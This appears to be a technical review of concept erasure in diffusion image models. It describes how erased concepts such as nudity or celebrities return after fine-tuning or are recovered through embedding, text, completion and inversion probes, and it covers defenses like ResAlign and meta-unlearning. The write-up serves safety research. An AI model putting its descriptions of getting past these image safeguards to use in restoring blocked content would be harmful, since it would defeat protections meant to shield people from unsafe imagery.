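Espresso also has a mathematical guarantee, which the other defenses lack. Das and colleagues proved that the filter's classification of an image cannot change if the image's embedding moves by less than a certain distance. For the concepts they tested, that distance was less than 0.15, while acceptable and unacceptable images were at least 7 apart. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny changes, and they call it loose.

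### A company's server or a downloaded model

For a company that runs the model on its own servers, an output filter is usually the better first choice. Users can't remove it, it barely slows image generation, and it doesn't affect the quality of permitted images. The company can retrain it in minutes when someone finds a new way around it. Users who can only type prompts can't supply embeddings directly, so AdvUnlearn's weakness on that probe matters less here, and its encoder could serve as a second layer of protection.

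The filter and AdvUnlearn don't help once people can download the model, because users can delete the filter and undo AdvUnlearn by restoring the original text encoder, which is public. RECE and STEREO change the image network, so they are better suited to a developer releasing a new model, provided the unedited version stays private.

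## 2024 to 2025: ordinary fine-tuning brings erased concepts back

People who download an image model often train it further. A few dozen pictures can teach it to draw their dog, a company's products or a particular art style, and some companies offer this fine-tuning as a service. Most of these users aren't interested in the erased concept, but *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warned that they could restore it by accident, because suppressed content reappeared even after fine-tuning on harmless pictures.

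This is resurgence, the return of an erased concept after later training that was not meant to restore it. The model starts drawing the concept again even though the added pictures don't show it. This differs from the growth of LAION, where the larger dataset contained more pictures of the unwanted concepts.

### Seven methods before and after harmless training

The widest test of resurgence, *Unstable Unlearning* by Suriyakumar and colleagues, compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, SDD, SalUn, UCE, MACE, Scissorhands and EraseDiff. Scissorhands, like SalUn, retrains the weights that matter most to the concept. EraseDiff treats erasure as one optimization problem nested inside another.

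The researchers tested four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and four kinds of unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each resulting model on pictures of the same general kind, without the erased concepts. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of ten others. The table shows the percentage of images in which a recognition program detected the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

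| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
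| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD's result for celebrities is close to the unedited model's score of about 96% in the MACE experiments, so fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure. EraseDiff had removed the three objects almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning they appeared in nearly every image.

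Some figures barely change after fine-tuning because the method had erased little to begin with. The unsafe-content test used prompts for which Stable Diffusion's images were inappropriate at least 70% of the time, and after erasure with UCE the rate was still 64.9%. SalUn also erased little in the object and unsafe-content tests. The Iron Man figures have wide margins of error, and MACE's apparent rise falls within them. The paper describes modest resurgence with MACE on all four tasks, but MACE's figure for objects fell slightly.

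UCE's result for celebrities is harder to dismiss. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the erasure lasts because UCE redirects a name straight to a broader concept, such as "a person", whereas MACE's closed-form step redirects only the surrounding words. Damage to the model could also contribute, since UCE preserves other celebrities poorly at this scale, and a model that draws celebrities badly may still do so after fine-tuning. Damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the erasure also lasted when the researchers erased only five or ten celebrities. Recognition stayed at 0.4% or below, even when they fine-tuned all of the image network's weights.

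The Stable Diffusion 2.1 tests covered only ESD, SDD and UCE, and left out the object task. After fine-tuning, ESD's score for erased celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, and its score for unsafe content rose from 15.5% to 78.0%. UCE's celebrity score stayed below 1%. Iron Man did not return with ESD.

### How unrelated the pictures were

The paper describes the fine-tuning pictures as unrelated to the erased concepts, but the celebrity pictures were not entirely unrelated. They showed other famous people, and some of their captions matched the test prompts except for the name. ESD had trained the model not to draw a recognizable face when asked for a portrait of any of a hundred celebrities. Fine-tuning then trained it to draw recognizable faces for ten others, and the effect seems to have carried over to the hundred who had been erased.

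The object test is better evidence because the new pictures showed things like trout, bees, roses, lobsters and oak trees, which have little in common with cars and ships. But their captions had the same simple form as the test prompts, so the model may have relearned something general about responding to prompts of that form.

Erased concepts came back without much training, either. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, fine-tuning on a fifth as many pictures as in the full set still brought recognition of them to 16%, and a very short run on the full set brought it to 12%.

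With ESD, resurgence rose sharply as the researchers erased more celebrities or objects. The other six methods showed no such pattern. The researchers couldn't run this comparison for fictional characters because erasing more than one badly damaged the others.

They also found that an erased object sometimes appears under a prompt for something else, which they call incidental resurgence. In one example, a model with automobiles erased drew one after fine-tuning when asked for an airplane. The highest rate across 2,000 prompts was 0.77%, or about 15 images, with SDD, and the researchers saw no cases with SalUn, Scissorhands or EraseDiff. They counted images in which the object appeared only after fine-tuning. They did not report how often the original Stable Diffusion also draws an object the prompt didn't ask for, so some of these cases may be ordinary errors that any version of the model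 would make.

### A linear model of resurgence

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a model simple enough to solve on paper. It takes no prompt and estimates the noise in an image by multiplying the noisy image by a single weight matrix, W. The loss is the usual squared error. Certain directions in the space of images represent the erased concept, and erasure is perfect if W produces no output in those directions.

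In a single erased direction, the matrix reduces to one weight, w. At a = 0.64, the noise level used as an example earlier, the noisy value is 0.8 × image + 0.6 × noise. The slope of the loss, which determines how training changes w, is:

slope = 2 × average of [(w × noisy value − noise) × noisy value]

After perfect erasure w is 0, so the slope is −2 times the average of noise × noisy value. The image and the noise are independent, so the image's part averages to zero. The noise has a variance of 1, so its part averages to 0.6, and the slope is −1.2. Training moves a weight against its slope, so w immediately starts to increase. At other noise levels the slope is −2√(1 − a), which is negative whenever the picture contains noise. This initial slope is the same whatever the fine-tuning images show.

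A weight that moves away from zero does not necessarily bring the concept back, however. The loss is lowest at:

w = 0.6 / (0.64v + 0.36)

Here v is the variance of the fine-tuning images in the erased direction. If v is 1, w settles at 0.6, and if v is 0, it settles at 1.67. For a noisy value of 1, subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling gives an image value of (1 − 0.6w)/0.8. This is 1.25 right after erasure, because the model leaves all the noise in place. After fine-tuning, it becomes 0.8 if v is 1 and 0 if v is 0. The model therefore learns to draw something in the erased direction again if the fine-tuning images vary there, and otherwise learns to clear the direction completely. Portraits of other celebrities presumably vary in many of the same directions as portraits of the erased ones.

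The published theorem gives a lower bound on the gradient, the set of slopes for all the weights:

size of the gradient in the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − a) × √γ

The term γ, which the paper calls leakage, is supposed to measure the overlap between the erased directions and the directions in which fine-tuning changes the model. The paper states that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. But γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix P_S P_C P_S, where P_C projects onto the erased directions and P_S projects onto the fine-tuning directions. The smallest eigenvalue reflects the direction with the least overlap, so a single direction with no overlap makes γ zero even if others overlap.

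Suppose images have only two dimensions, the erased direction is horizontal, and fine-tuning acts along the diagonal. The two directions overlap, but P_S turns a vector perpendicular to the diagonal into zero, so γ is 0 and the theorem guarantees only that the gradient is at least 0. A more generous reading, which ignores vectors outside the fine-tuning directions, gives γ = 0.5 and a bound of 0.85, still below the true value of 1.2. If fine-tuning also acts along the vertical, it covers the whole plane, including the erased direction. Yet γ falls back to 0 even on the generous reading, because a vertical vector has no horizontal part.

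As written, γ is zero unless the erased directions span the entire space, so the theorem is true but almost uninformative. The direct calculation, which follows from a lemma in the paper's appendix, gives a stronger result. A second theorem, which contains the same γ, shows that weights can change most in directions where the fine-tuning images vary least. The researchers interpret this as an amplification of resurgence. In the one-direction example, however, the largest change is to w = 1.67, where the model learns to clear the erased direction rather than draw in it.

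The analysis also leaves out prompts, although methods such as ESD and UCE mainly change how a model responds to a name. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to nonlinear models. The calculation shows why erased weights don't stay at zero during further training, but not why erased celebrities came back with ESD and not with UCE.

### More tests of reversibility

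In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) controlled the fine-tuning pictures more carefully. To test a model with golf balls erased, they chose ten other concepts, ranging from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used a classifier to remove any pictures that contained a golf ball, then trained the model on the ten concepts one after another.

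With ESD, golf balls appeared in none of the test images after erasure, but in 34% after four concepts, 53% after seven and 54% after all ten. The share rose from 0% to 15% with MACE and from 1% to 11% with UCE. These results support the main finding of *Unstable Unlearning*. UCE did less well on Van Gogh's style, which a classifier recognized in 31% of images before fine-tuning and 53% afterwards.

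The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) describes the ten concepts as starting with the least similar in one place and the most similar in another, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning on golf clubs or piano keyboards brought back the first golf balls.

Nudity returned with every method that had removed most of it. The share of images showing nudity rose from 24% to 73% with ESD and from 16% to 70% with MACE, compared with 95% for the original model. With Receler, another erasure method, the share rose from 0% to 61%, even though Receler had kept golf balls at 4%. The researchers did not count MACE or Receler as failures in this test because they also required the images to match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did. A developer trying to prevent nudity would still consider these methods to have failed. The test used only 20 prompts, so the exact percentages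 are uncertain.

AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE prepare a model for unusual inputs, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety methods, includes examples of models that produced harmful images after harmless fine-tuning, even though one of these methods had made them safe.

A related experiment on data unlearning in image classifiers, a different kind of model, suggests that the forgotten information often stays in the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) removed the influence of particular training examples and then trained the classifiers only on the remaining ones. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, even though the later training included none of them.

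Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that light training aimed at an erased concept could restore it after either ESD or UCE, often with high visual quality. UCE's resistance to harmless fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that its erasure is permanent.

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress a concept without removing it. They may well be right, but one of their tests used a training method designed to teach models new subjects from a few pictures, so the result needs a comparison with a model that never learned the concept. Later researchers trained such a model.

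### Training a model to resist later training

A developer could erase the concept again after each round of fine-tuning, but not in copies that users train on their own computers. Repeated erasure also damages the model. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found that most existing methods broke down after erasing three to five concepts in a row. Other researchers have tried to prepare the model before release by simulating the training users might do.

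Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, worked on the harder case of someone who deliberately trains the concept back in. They observed that an erased model still knows related things, such as skin in the case of nudity, which make relearning easier. Their method, meta-unlearning, adds a second goal to an ordinary erasure method such as ESD. It repeatedly simulates a short period of fine-tuning on the erased concept and adjusts the starting weights to minimize this loss:

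meta loss = −error on the erased concept after fine-tuning − ζ × increase in error on retained concepts

The number ζ (zeta) balances the two parts. The first makes the erased concept harder to relearn, and the second causes relearning to damage the retained concepts. Gao and colleagues call this damage self-destruction.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the error on the erased concept is (2, 0), and the gradient of the error on the retained concepts is (−1, 1). A small training step of size 0.1 toward relearning the erased concept lowers the first weight by 0.2. The error on the erased concept falls by about 0.4, but the error on the retained concepts rises by about 0.2 because the two gradients point partly in opposite directions. Meta-unlearning is designed to create this conflict and to shrink the erased concept's gradient, which slows relearning.

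The conflict works in both directions. A step of the same size toward drawing the retained concepts better would raise the error on the erased concept by 0.2. This may explain why the method did well with harmless fine-tuning, even though its designers had simulated only the harmful kind. On prompts that nearly always produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary ESD produced it 6% of the time before harmless fine-tuning and 15% after the longest run. With meta-unlearning added, the rate rose from 0% to 4%. UCE's rate rose from 17% to 27% without meta-unlearning and from 1% to 4% with it.

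Meta-unlearning was less effective against deliberate training on nudity. After the longest run on a varied set of nude pictures, ESD reached 35% without meta-unlearning and 26% with it, while SDD reached 54% and 49%. The self-destruction seems to be temporary. When the researchers trained a protected model on nudity and prompted it for a woman, the first image had no human features, but later ones were better, though still of fairly low quality. Meta-unlearning also barely affected a text probe, which recovered nudity from RECE's model in 65% of cases without it and 63% with it.

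### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, designed a method called ResAlign mainly for harmless fine-tuning. Its loss has three parts:

total loss = erasing loss + α × change on retained prompts + β × (erasing loss after fine-tuning − erasing loss before)

The erasing loss is low when the model draws nudity badly. The last part penalizes any recovery during simulated fine-tuning. The weights of the second and third parts are α and β.

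Reducing the last part requires knowing how a change to the starting weights would affect the weights after fine-tuning. Tracing this through every training step takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning ends near where it started, at the weights that minimize the fine-tuning loss plus half the squared distance from the starting point. For a single weight, this gives a simple rule:

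change in final weight = change in starting weight / (1 + h)

Here h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, or how quickly its slope changes. If h is 0.25, moving the starting weight by 1 moves the final weight by 0.8. According to Li and colleagues, meta-unlearning in effect treats this 0.8 as 1.

ResAlign also varies the pictures and training methods used in the simulated fine-tuning. This variation mattered much more than the calculation. In one test, detectors flagged 22.7% of images after fine-tuning when the model had none of these protections. The calculation alone reduced that to 18.3%, varied pictures brought it down to 3.2%, and varied training methods brought it down to 1.9%.

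The table gives the share of images that a nudity detector flagged on I2P's sexual prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used either 200 pictures of people and art styles from DreamBench++ or 100 pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of images that Stable Diffusion users made. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, by Pan, Gao and colleagues, proposes an earlier defense that tries to move the model's representations of harmful and harmless pictures further apart. The defense has two versions, and the table shows the one that erases better.

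| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0% | – | – | 16.90 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 |
| Pan and colleagues | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.21 |
| Meta-unlearning | – | 11.3% | 15.2% | – |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 |

AdvUnlearn produced very little nudity at first, but nearly as much as the original model after training on DiffusionDB, probably because it leaves the image network unchanged. ResAlign did best in every column except FID, where it was slightly worse than ESD and the original model. It also kept detections at 0.5% or below when the researchers taught the model a particular dog, Pokémon characters, faces or art styles, and the model learned these subjects about as well as the original did.

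The DiffusionDB results may overstate how much nudity returns after completely harmless training. Li and colleagues call both sets of pictures benign, but mention a publisher's assurance of no harmful content only for DreamBench++. Even a few suggestive pictures among the 100 from DiffusionDB could account for some of the difference between the two columns.

ResAlign erases by gradient ascent, so prompts for nudity or related subjects can produce distorted, mosaic-like images, a flaw that FID doesn't capture. Using the loss from ESD or Ablating Concepts instead gives more sensible images but weakens the protection. With ESD's loss, detectors flagged 6.1% of images before fine-tuning and 8.2% or 11.8% afterwards, depending on which of two image sets was used for fine-tuning. With the loss from Ablating Concepts, the rate was 12.3% before fine-tuning and more than 16% after fine-tuning on either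 set.

Protection also weakened as Li and colleagues mixed more explicit pictures into the fine-tuning data. Once such pictures made up a fifth of the data, most of the other methods came close to the original model's rate. ResAlign's rate stayed well below theirs but also rose. Li and colleagues doubt that any method can fully prevent deliberate relearning.

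## 2025 to 2026: testing whether a concept is gone or only avoided

When fine-tuning brings back an erased concept, it is hard to tell whether the model had kept the concept or relearned it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for erased concepts without changing the model's weights, to find out whether erasure removes a concept from the network or only keeps ordinary prompts from reaching it.

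### Avoidance and removal

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. The first, guidance-based avoidance, interferes with guidance so that the concept's name steers the image toward something else. The second, destruction-based removal, makes the model less likely to draw the concept at all, even without a prompt, while guidance keeps working.

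Bayes' rule separates the two:

P(image | prompt) ∝ P(image) × P(prompt | image)

Removing a concept from a model changes P(image), which describes what the model draws without a prompt. If the model only avoids the concept, the change is in P(prompt | image), which describes how well the prompt fits each image.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's unprompted images shows a church, and that the word "church" multiplies the odds of one by 10,000. The odds are then about 10 to 1, so 91% of prompted images show a church. Avoidance cancels the word's effect, and the rate drops to 0.1%. Removal might instead lower the unprompted rate to one in a billion, so that only 0.001% of prompted images show a church even if the word has its usual effect. Someone testing with ordinary prompts would see almost no churches in either case. But a different cue that also multiplies the odds by 10,000, such as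 a half-drawn steeple, would return the avoiding model to 91% and leave the other at 0.001%.

Removing a concept should also affect other images more than avoiding it does, because removal has to change the layers that draw the concept, and other images depend on those layers. Avoidance can leave them mostly intact. The two mechanisms should also produce different substitute images. Lu and colleagues compared the pictures a model produced for the concept's name as they erased it more and more strongly. With ESD, the concept gave way abruptly to varied images like those the model draws without a prompt. With gradient ascent and task vectors, it degraded gradually into something similar. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

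### Probing seven methods

The researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three painters, generating more than 100,000 images. Their probes differ in what they give the model:

- Input probes supply unusual text, or an embedding fitted to pictures of the concept.
- The fill-in probe supplies a picture of the concept with the middle blanked out.
- In the completion probe, the original model starts an image and the erased model finishes it.
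- The noise probe adds extra randomness during generation, so that the image can reach possibilities it would normally miss.
- The classifier probe uses a separate network, trained to recognize the concept in unfinished images, to push the image toward it.

The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept under four of these conditions, and how often it recognized concepts that were not supposed to change.

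| Method | Plain name | Embedding probe | Text probe | Completion probe | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
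| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods seem to work when the prompt uses the concept's plain name. The embedding probe, however, recovers the concept in 71.2% of cases from UCE's models and in 0.6% from gradient ascent's. RECE looks almost as good as gradient ascent on the text probe alone, but its models drew the concept in nearly half the cases when they completed an image the original model had started.

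STEREO, which collects inputs that restore the concept before erasing it, did well against both input probes. In the completion probe, the STEREO model drew the concept in 3.2% of cases when it took over from the original model early and 21.2% when it took over somewhat later. The original model draws more of the picture when the handover is later, so some of that increase may not come from anything STEREO failed to erase. But the gradient ascent model drew the concept in only 3.2% of cases with the same later handover, so evidently not every model completes the concept when given an unfinished image of it.

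The erasure methods differed little on the fill-in probe. The classifier recognized the concept in 77.7% of the pictures completed by the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those completed by the erased models. But most of each picture was still visible, so the classifier may often have recognized the concept from that part alone. The differences were clearer in CLIP similarity, which the researchers measured only on the filled-in area: 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

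The noise probe recovered the concept in 22% of cases with UCE, 28% with ESD-u and 31% with ESD-x. It found churches in some models where both input probes had failed. However, CLIP chose the best of 24 attempts for each prompt. If a single attempt succeeded 1% of the time, 24 independent attempts would produce at least one success 21% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain much of the gain. The classifier probe found traces of concepts even in models where other probes had failed, but the classifier had itself learned what the concept looks like.

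Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept but leave its underlying representation in place. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x because every kind of probe supports this conclusion. The other methods are harder to classify as either avoiding or removing a concept, and the researchers say the division isn't absolute.

### Thorough erasure and an intact model

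In the table, the methods that best resisted the embedding probe also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The three with recovery below 10% had between 52% and 60% accuracy on those concepts, and the other four had between 70% and 75%.

General damage to a model might also lower recovery, but it can't explain a difference this large. Gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 70% of UCE's. The embedding probe recovered the erased concept in only 0.6% of cases, when it should have recovered it in roughly 50% if that concept had been damaged only as much as the unrelated ones.

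The same trade-off appears in much simpler systems. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines small networks that learn to detect logical clauses, which researchers can inspect more directly than image models. Erasing one clause without harming detection of the others left residual knowledge of it in the network. This makes it less likely that the seven methods were simply badly designed, though it doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable in image models. STEREO's designers had reported very little loss of image quality when erasing nudity, so the severity of the trade-off may also depend on the concept and on how researchers measure the damage.

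### Describing a concept without naming it

Many of these probes give the model some information about what the concept looks like. A written description gives much less, because the model has to connect the words with a picture itself. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, using both the concepts' names and descriptions written by ChatGPT. A description of a dog might mention its wagging tail and fondness for walks without using the word "dog".

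The researchers also gave the same prompts to the unedited model, a comparison that many earlier tests of indirect prompts lacked. The table shows how often a detector found the concept, first for prompts that used its name and then for prompts that used a long description. The unsafe content covers the seven I2P categories.

| Concepts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
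| Objects | 94.3% → 76.8% | 10.3% → 38.3% | 17.4% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 29.5% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% → 7.5% | 3.2% → 2.1% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| Art styles | 67.8% → 10.9% | 1.7% → 4.5% | 4.7% → 6.0% | 3.6% → 6.9% |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% → 39.4% | 19.5% → 29.3% | 37.6% → 33.3% | 18.6% → 34.5% |
| Brand logos | 42.7% → 15.8% | 9.9% → 10.8% | 6.4% → 11.5% | 10.2% → 10.5% |

MACE almost completely removed objects that prompts named, but they still appeared in 29.5% of images when prompts described them instead. The original model drew them from the same descriptions in 76.8% of images, so MACE prevented more than half of those cases. It had much less effect on unsafe content, which descriptions produced in 34.5% of images, compared with 39.4% before erasure.

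The low figures for celebrities are weak evidence of erasure. The first column shows that the original model could rarely draw the right person from a description, so the methods had almost nothing to suppress. The same applies, less strongly, to art styles and logos.

The other two methods were much weaker on objects. After Ablating Concepts, the model still drew the named object in 83.5% of images. After Forget-Me-Not, which the researchers ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it did so in 94.2%, slightly more than the 92.7% for that model without erasure. The stronger methods again had side effects. After MACE erased an object, the model drew randomly chosen other objects in 91.6% of images but similar ones in only 79.4%, while the original model drew both in about 94%.

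For objects, EMMA is good evidence that the concept remains in the model. The prompt contained no picture of a dog and no embedding fitted to one, so the model must have supplied the dog's appearance. Wei and colleagues conclude that no current method can fully eliminate a concept, but their results support this only for the five methods they tested, the newest from 2024.

### Starting from an embedding or a picture

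In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested inputs that carry more of the concept. People often supply such inputs for legitimate editing or personalization. The researchers erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, whose training includes prompts designed to bring the concept back. The table shows the share of images in which a detector found the erased category.

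| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Text probe | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding fitted on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding fitted on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture inverted with the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model scored 96.1% on plain prompts, so the scores in several of the later rows are close to those of a model with no erasure. Receler's training protected it well against text, only partly against embeddings, and hardly at all against inverted pictures.

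It is less clear what these figures show about the information left in the erased model. *PROBE* (2026), which describes a similar test for video generators, argues that a concept recovered through an embedding must come from the model. The test freezes all the weights and fits only one new embedding, so the paper reasons that it adds no capacity to the network and that anything it recovers was already there.

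Freezing the weights prevents relearning in the weights, but the embedding is fitted to examples of the concept and stores information from them. Weng and colleagues describe the same technique, called textual inversion, as a way to give a model a personal subject from reference images without retraining it. A model can therefore draw something from a fitted embedding that it could not have drawn by name before. An embedding of a few hundred numbers can't hold complete instructions for drawing a truck, so the model must supply most of the picture. The probe doesn't show whether the model does this from a stored concept of a truck or by combining wheels, windows and boxes learned from other vehicles.

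The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Inversion runs the generation process backward, from a finished picture to a noisy latent, and the model then generates an image from that latent. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the latent still carries information about the concept, and it can carry everything the model needs to reproduce it.

A network that has learned nothing and always estimates the noise as zero would score as high as the detector allows. In the sampler used in the test, moving from a = 0.64 to the noisier level a = 0.16 would multiply every value by √(0.16/0.64), or 0.5, and moving back would multiply it by 2. A value of 0.8 would become 0.4 and then 0.8 again, so the original picture would return intact. UCE's score of 94.9% therefore doesn't establish whether the model retains any knowledge of airplanes.

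The row for pictures inverted with the original model is somewhat better evidence, because inversion and generation use different networks and their errors no longer cancel automatically. UCE's 95.2% suggests that its estimates without a prompt are still close to the original model's. ESD's figure may be lower because its loss allows its estimates without a prompt to drift.

All the inversion figures in the table are for an empty prompt. When the researchers named the erased category instead, recovery with the erased model's own inversion was lower, though still above 50%. This is the most telling result, because naming an airplane should make an airplane more likely in an unedited model. In the erased models, the name pushed the image away from what was already in the latent, as expected if the models were avoiding the concept.

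Weng and colleagues also propose a defense that finds the part of the unfinished image that corresponds to the concept and replaces it with noise. This reduced recovery from the erased models' own inversions to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, though, anyone who downloads the model can leave the defense out.

### SAE-Audit: restoring part of the original model's activity

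In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal activity. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits this activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared the activity for pairs of prompts that described the same scene with and without the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. From this they identified features that responded to the target in the original model but more weakly after erasure. They then added the original model's response on a few dozen of these features to the edited model's activity while it generated new scenes.

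The researchers also added the same values to randomly chosen features as a control, because random changes to a network might also affect the images it produces. They counted a concept as recovered only if the detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

Six erasure methods and 13 concepts gave 78 combinations. Eleven had too few usable cases, since each case required the original model to draw the concept and the edited model to suppress it. Of the other 67, 40 met the standard for recovery:

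| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

Bicycles came back in every test image with ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and MACE. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of cases, depending on the method, compared with at most 6% for random features. Monet's style never came back, and all five recovered styles were imitations of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. A further check suggested that the detector was partly responding to dots in general.

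The rarity of recovered styles doesn't show that the methods erase styles more thoroughly than objects. Styles may be spread over too many features for a small selection to capture. When Shi and colleagues added the full average difference in activity between the paired prompts, instead of reducing it to a few features, they restored styles in 37% of cases, compared with 24% with their own probe. The full difference brought back brushwork characteristic of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, but it did much worse than their probe on objects.

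The totals are also probably too high. The researchers ran two versions of the audit, which chose different places in the network, and counted a combination as recovered if either version succeeded. One version recovered 22 combinations and the other 37. The researchers also used results from the test scenes when designing the method, and they call the main experiment exploratory. In the main results, cats returned in 76% of cases after erasure with UCE. In a new test with the probe fixed in advance, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, or 15%, compared with none for random features. That 15-point difference would have missed the researchers' own 20-point standard.

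Detector results can also mislead. Some images had cat fur but no cat, and some of the recovered bicycles were repeated frames that had displaced the person in the prompt. Human ratings of a sample of cat images supported the method more clearly, with a recognizable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. In a small trial on the newer FLUX model, where double projections had erased a dog breed, the figures were 11 of 48 for the method and 8 of 48 for the control, a difference too small to mean much.

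Shi and colleagues also tried the noise probe, with one attempt per case. It succeeded 4% of the time, which supports the suspicion that repeated attempts accounted for much of the earlier figures.

### Accepting a concept and having kept it

The random control shows that the content of the added signal matters, but it can't show that the edited model kept the concept, because the signal came from the original model.

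In the two-dimensional example of a closed-form edit, the new weights map the target, (1, 0), to its anchor, (0, 1). Adding the difference between the original and edited models' outputs, (1, −1), restores (1, 0). This correction is added from outside, so it works whatever the edited weights contain. The later layers still have to turn (1, 0) into a picture, so if the target appears, those layers can still produce it from that output.

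That was to be expected for the five methods that edited only cross-attention. ESD-u is more informative because it changes the other layers. Bicycles, trucks, nudity, Seurat's style and *Star Wars* stormtroopers still came back after ESD-u, while cats and fire hydrants did not meet the standard.

Even there, the signal may have carried much of the concept. In another control, it could make the target appear when the prompt didn't mention it, so it worked as a request by itself. Shi and colleagues write that the audit measures how the model responds to the supplied signal, and that the model might be bypassing the blocked route or building the target from the supplied information. They consider it unresolved how much of the concept the edited model retains. They add that a failed recovery rules out recovery only with the signals, places and strengths they tried.

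EMMA's descriptions avoid most of this difficulty for everyday objects, and the results suggest that the models still retain those concepts after erasure. The original model can't draw some concepts from a description, including most celebrities. Only the stronger probes can test for these, and their results need a different comparison.

### What would show that a concept is gone

None of the recovery rates above is compared with the rate for a model of the same design that never learned the concept. Suppose an embedding probe recovers trucks from an erased model in 60% of cases. If it also produces trucks from a model trained without them in 55% of cases, the probe itself accounts for most of the result. If the second figure is 2%, the erased model has almost certainly kept some knowledge of trucks.

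An erased model that has lost a concept should do no better than the baseline on any kind of probe, even when the probes are given more attempts. It should also draw everything else about as well as before, since a model that produced only noise would pass every recovery test.

Another check, based on the definition of removal, is to generate images without a prompt and count how many show the concept. This gives the model no information about the concept, but it needs very large samples. If none of n images shows the concept, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the original model draws the concept in 1 of 1,000 unprompted images, it would take about 3,000 images without a single example just to show that the rate had fallen. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about 3 million.

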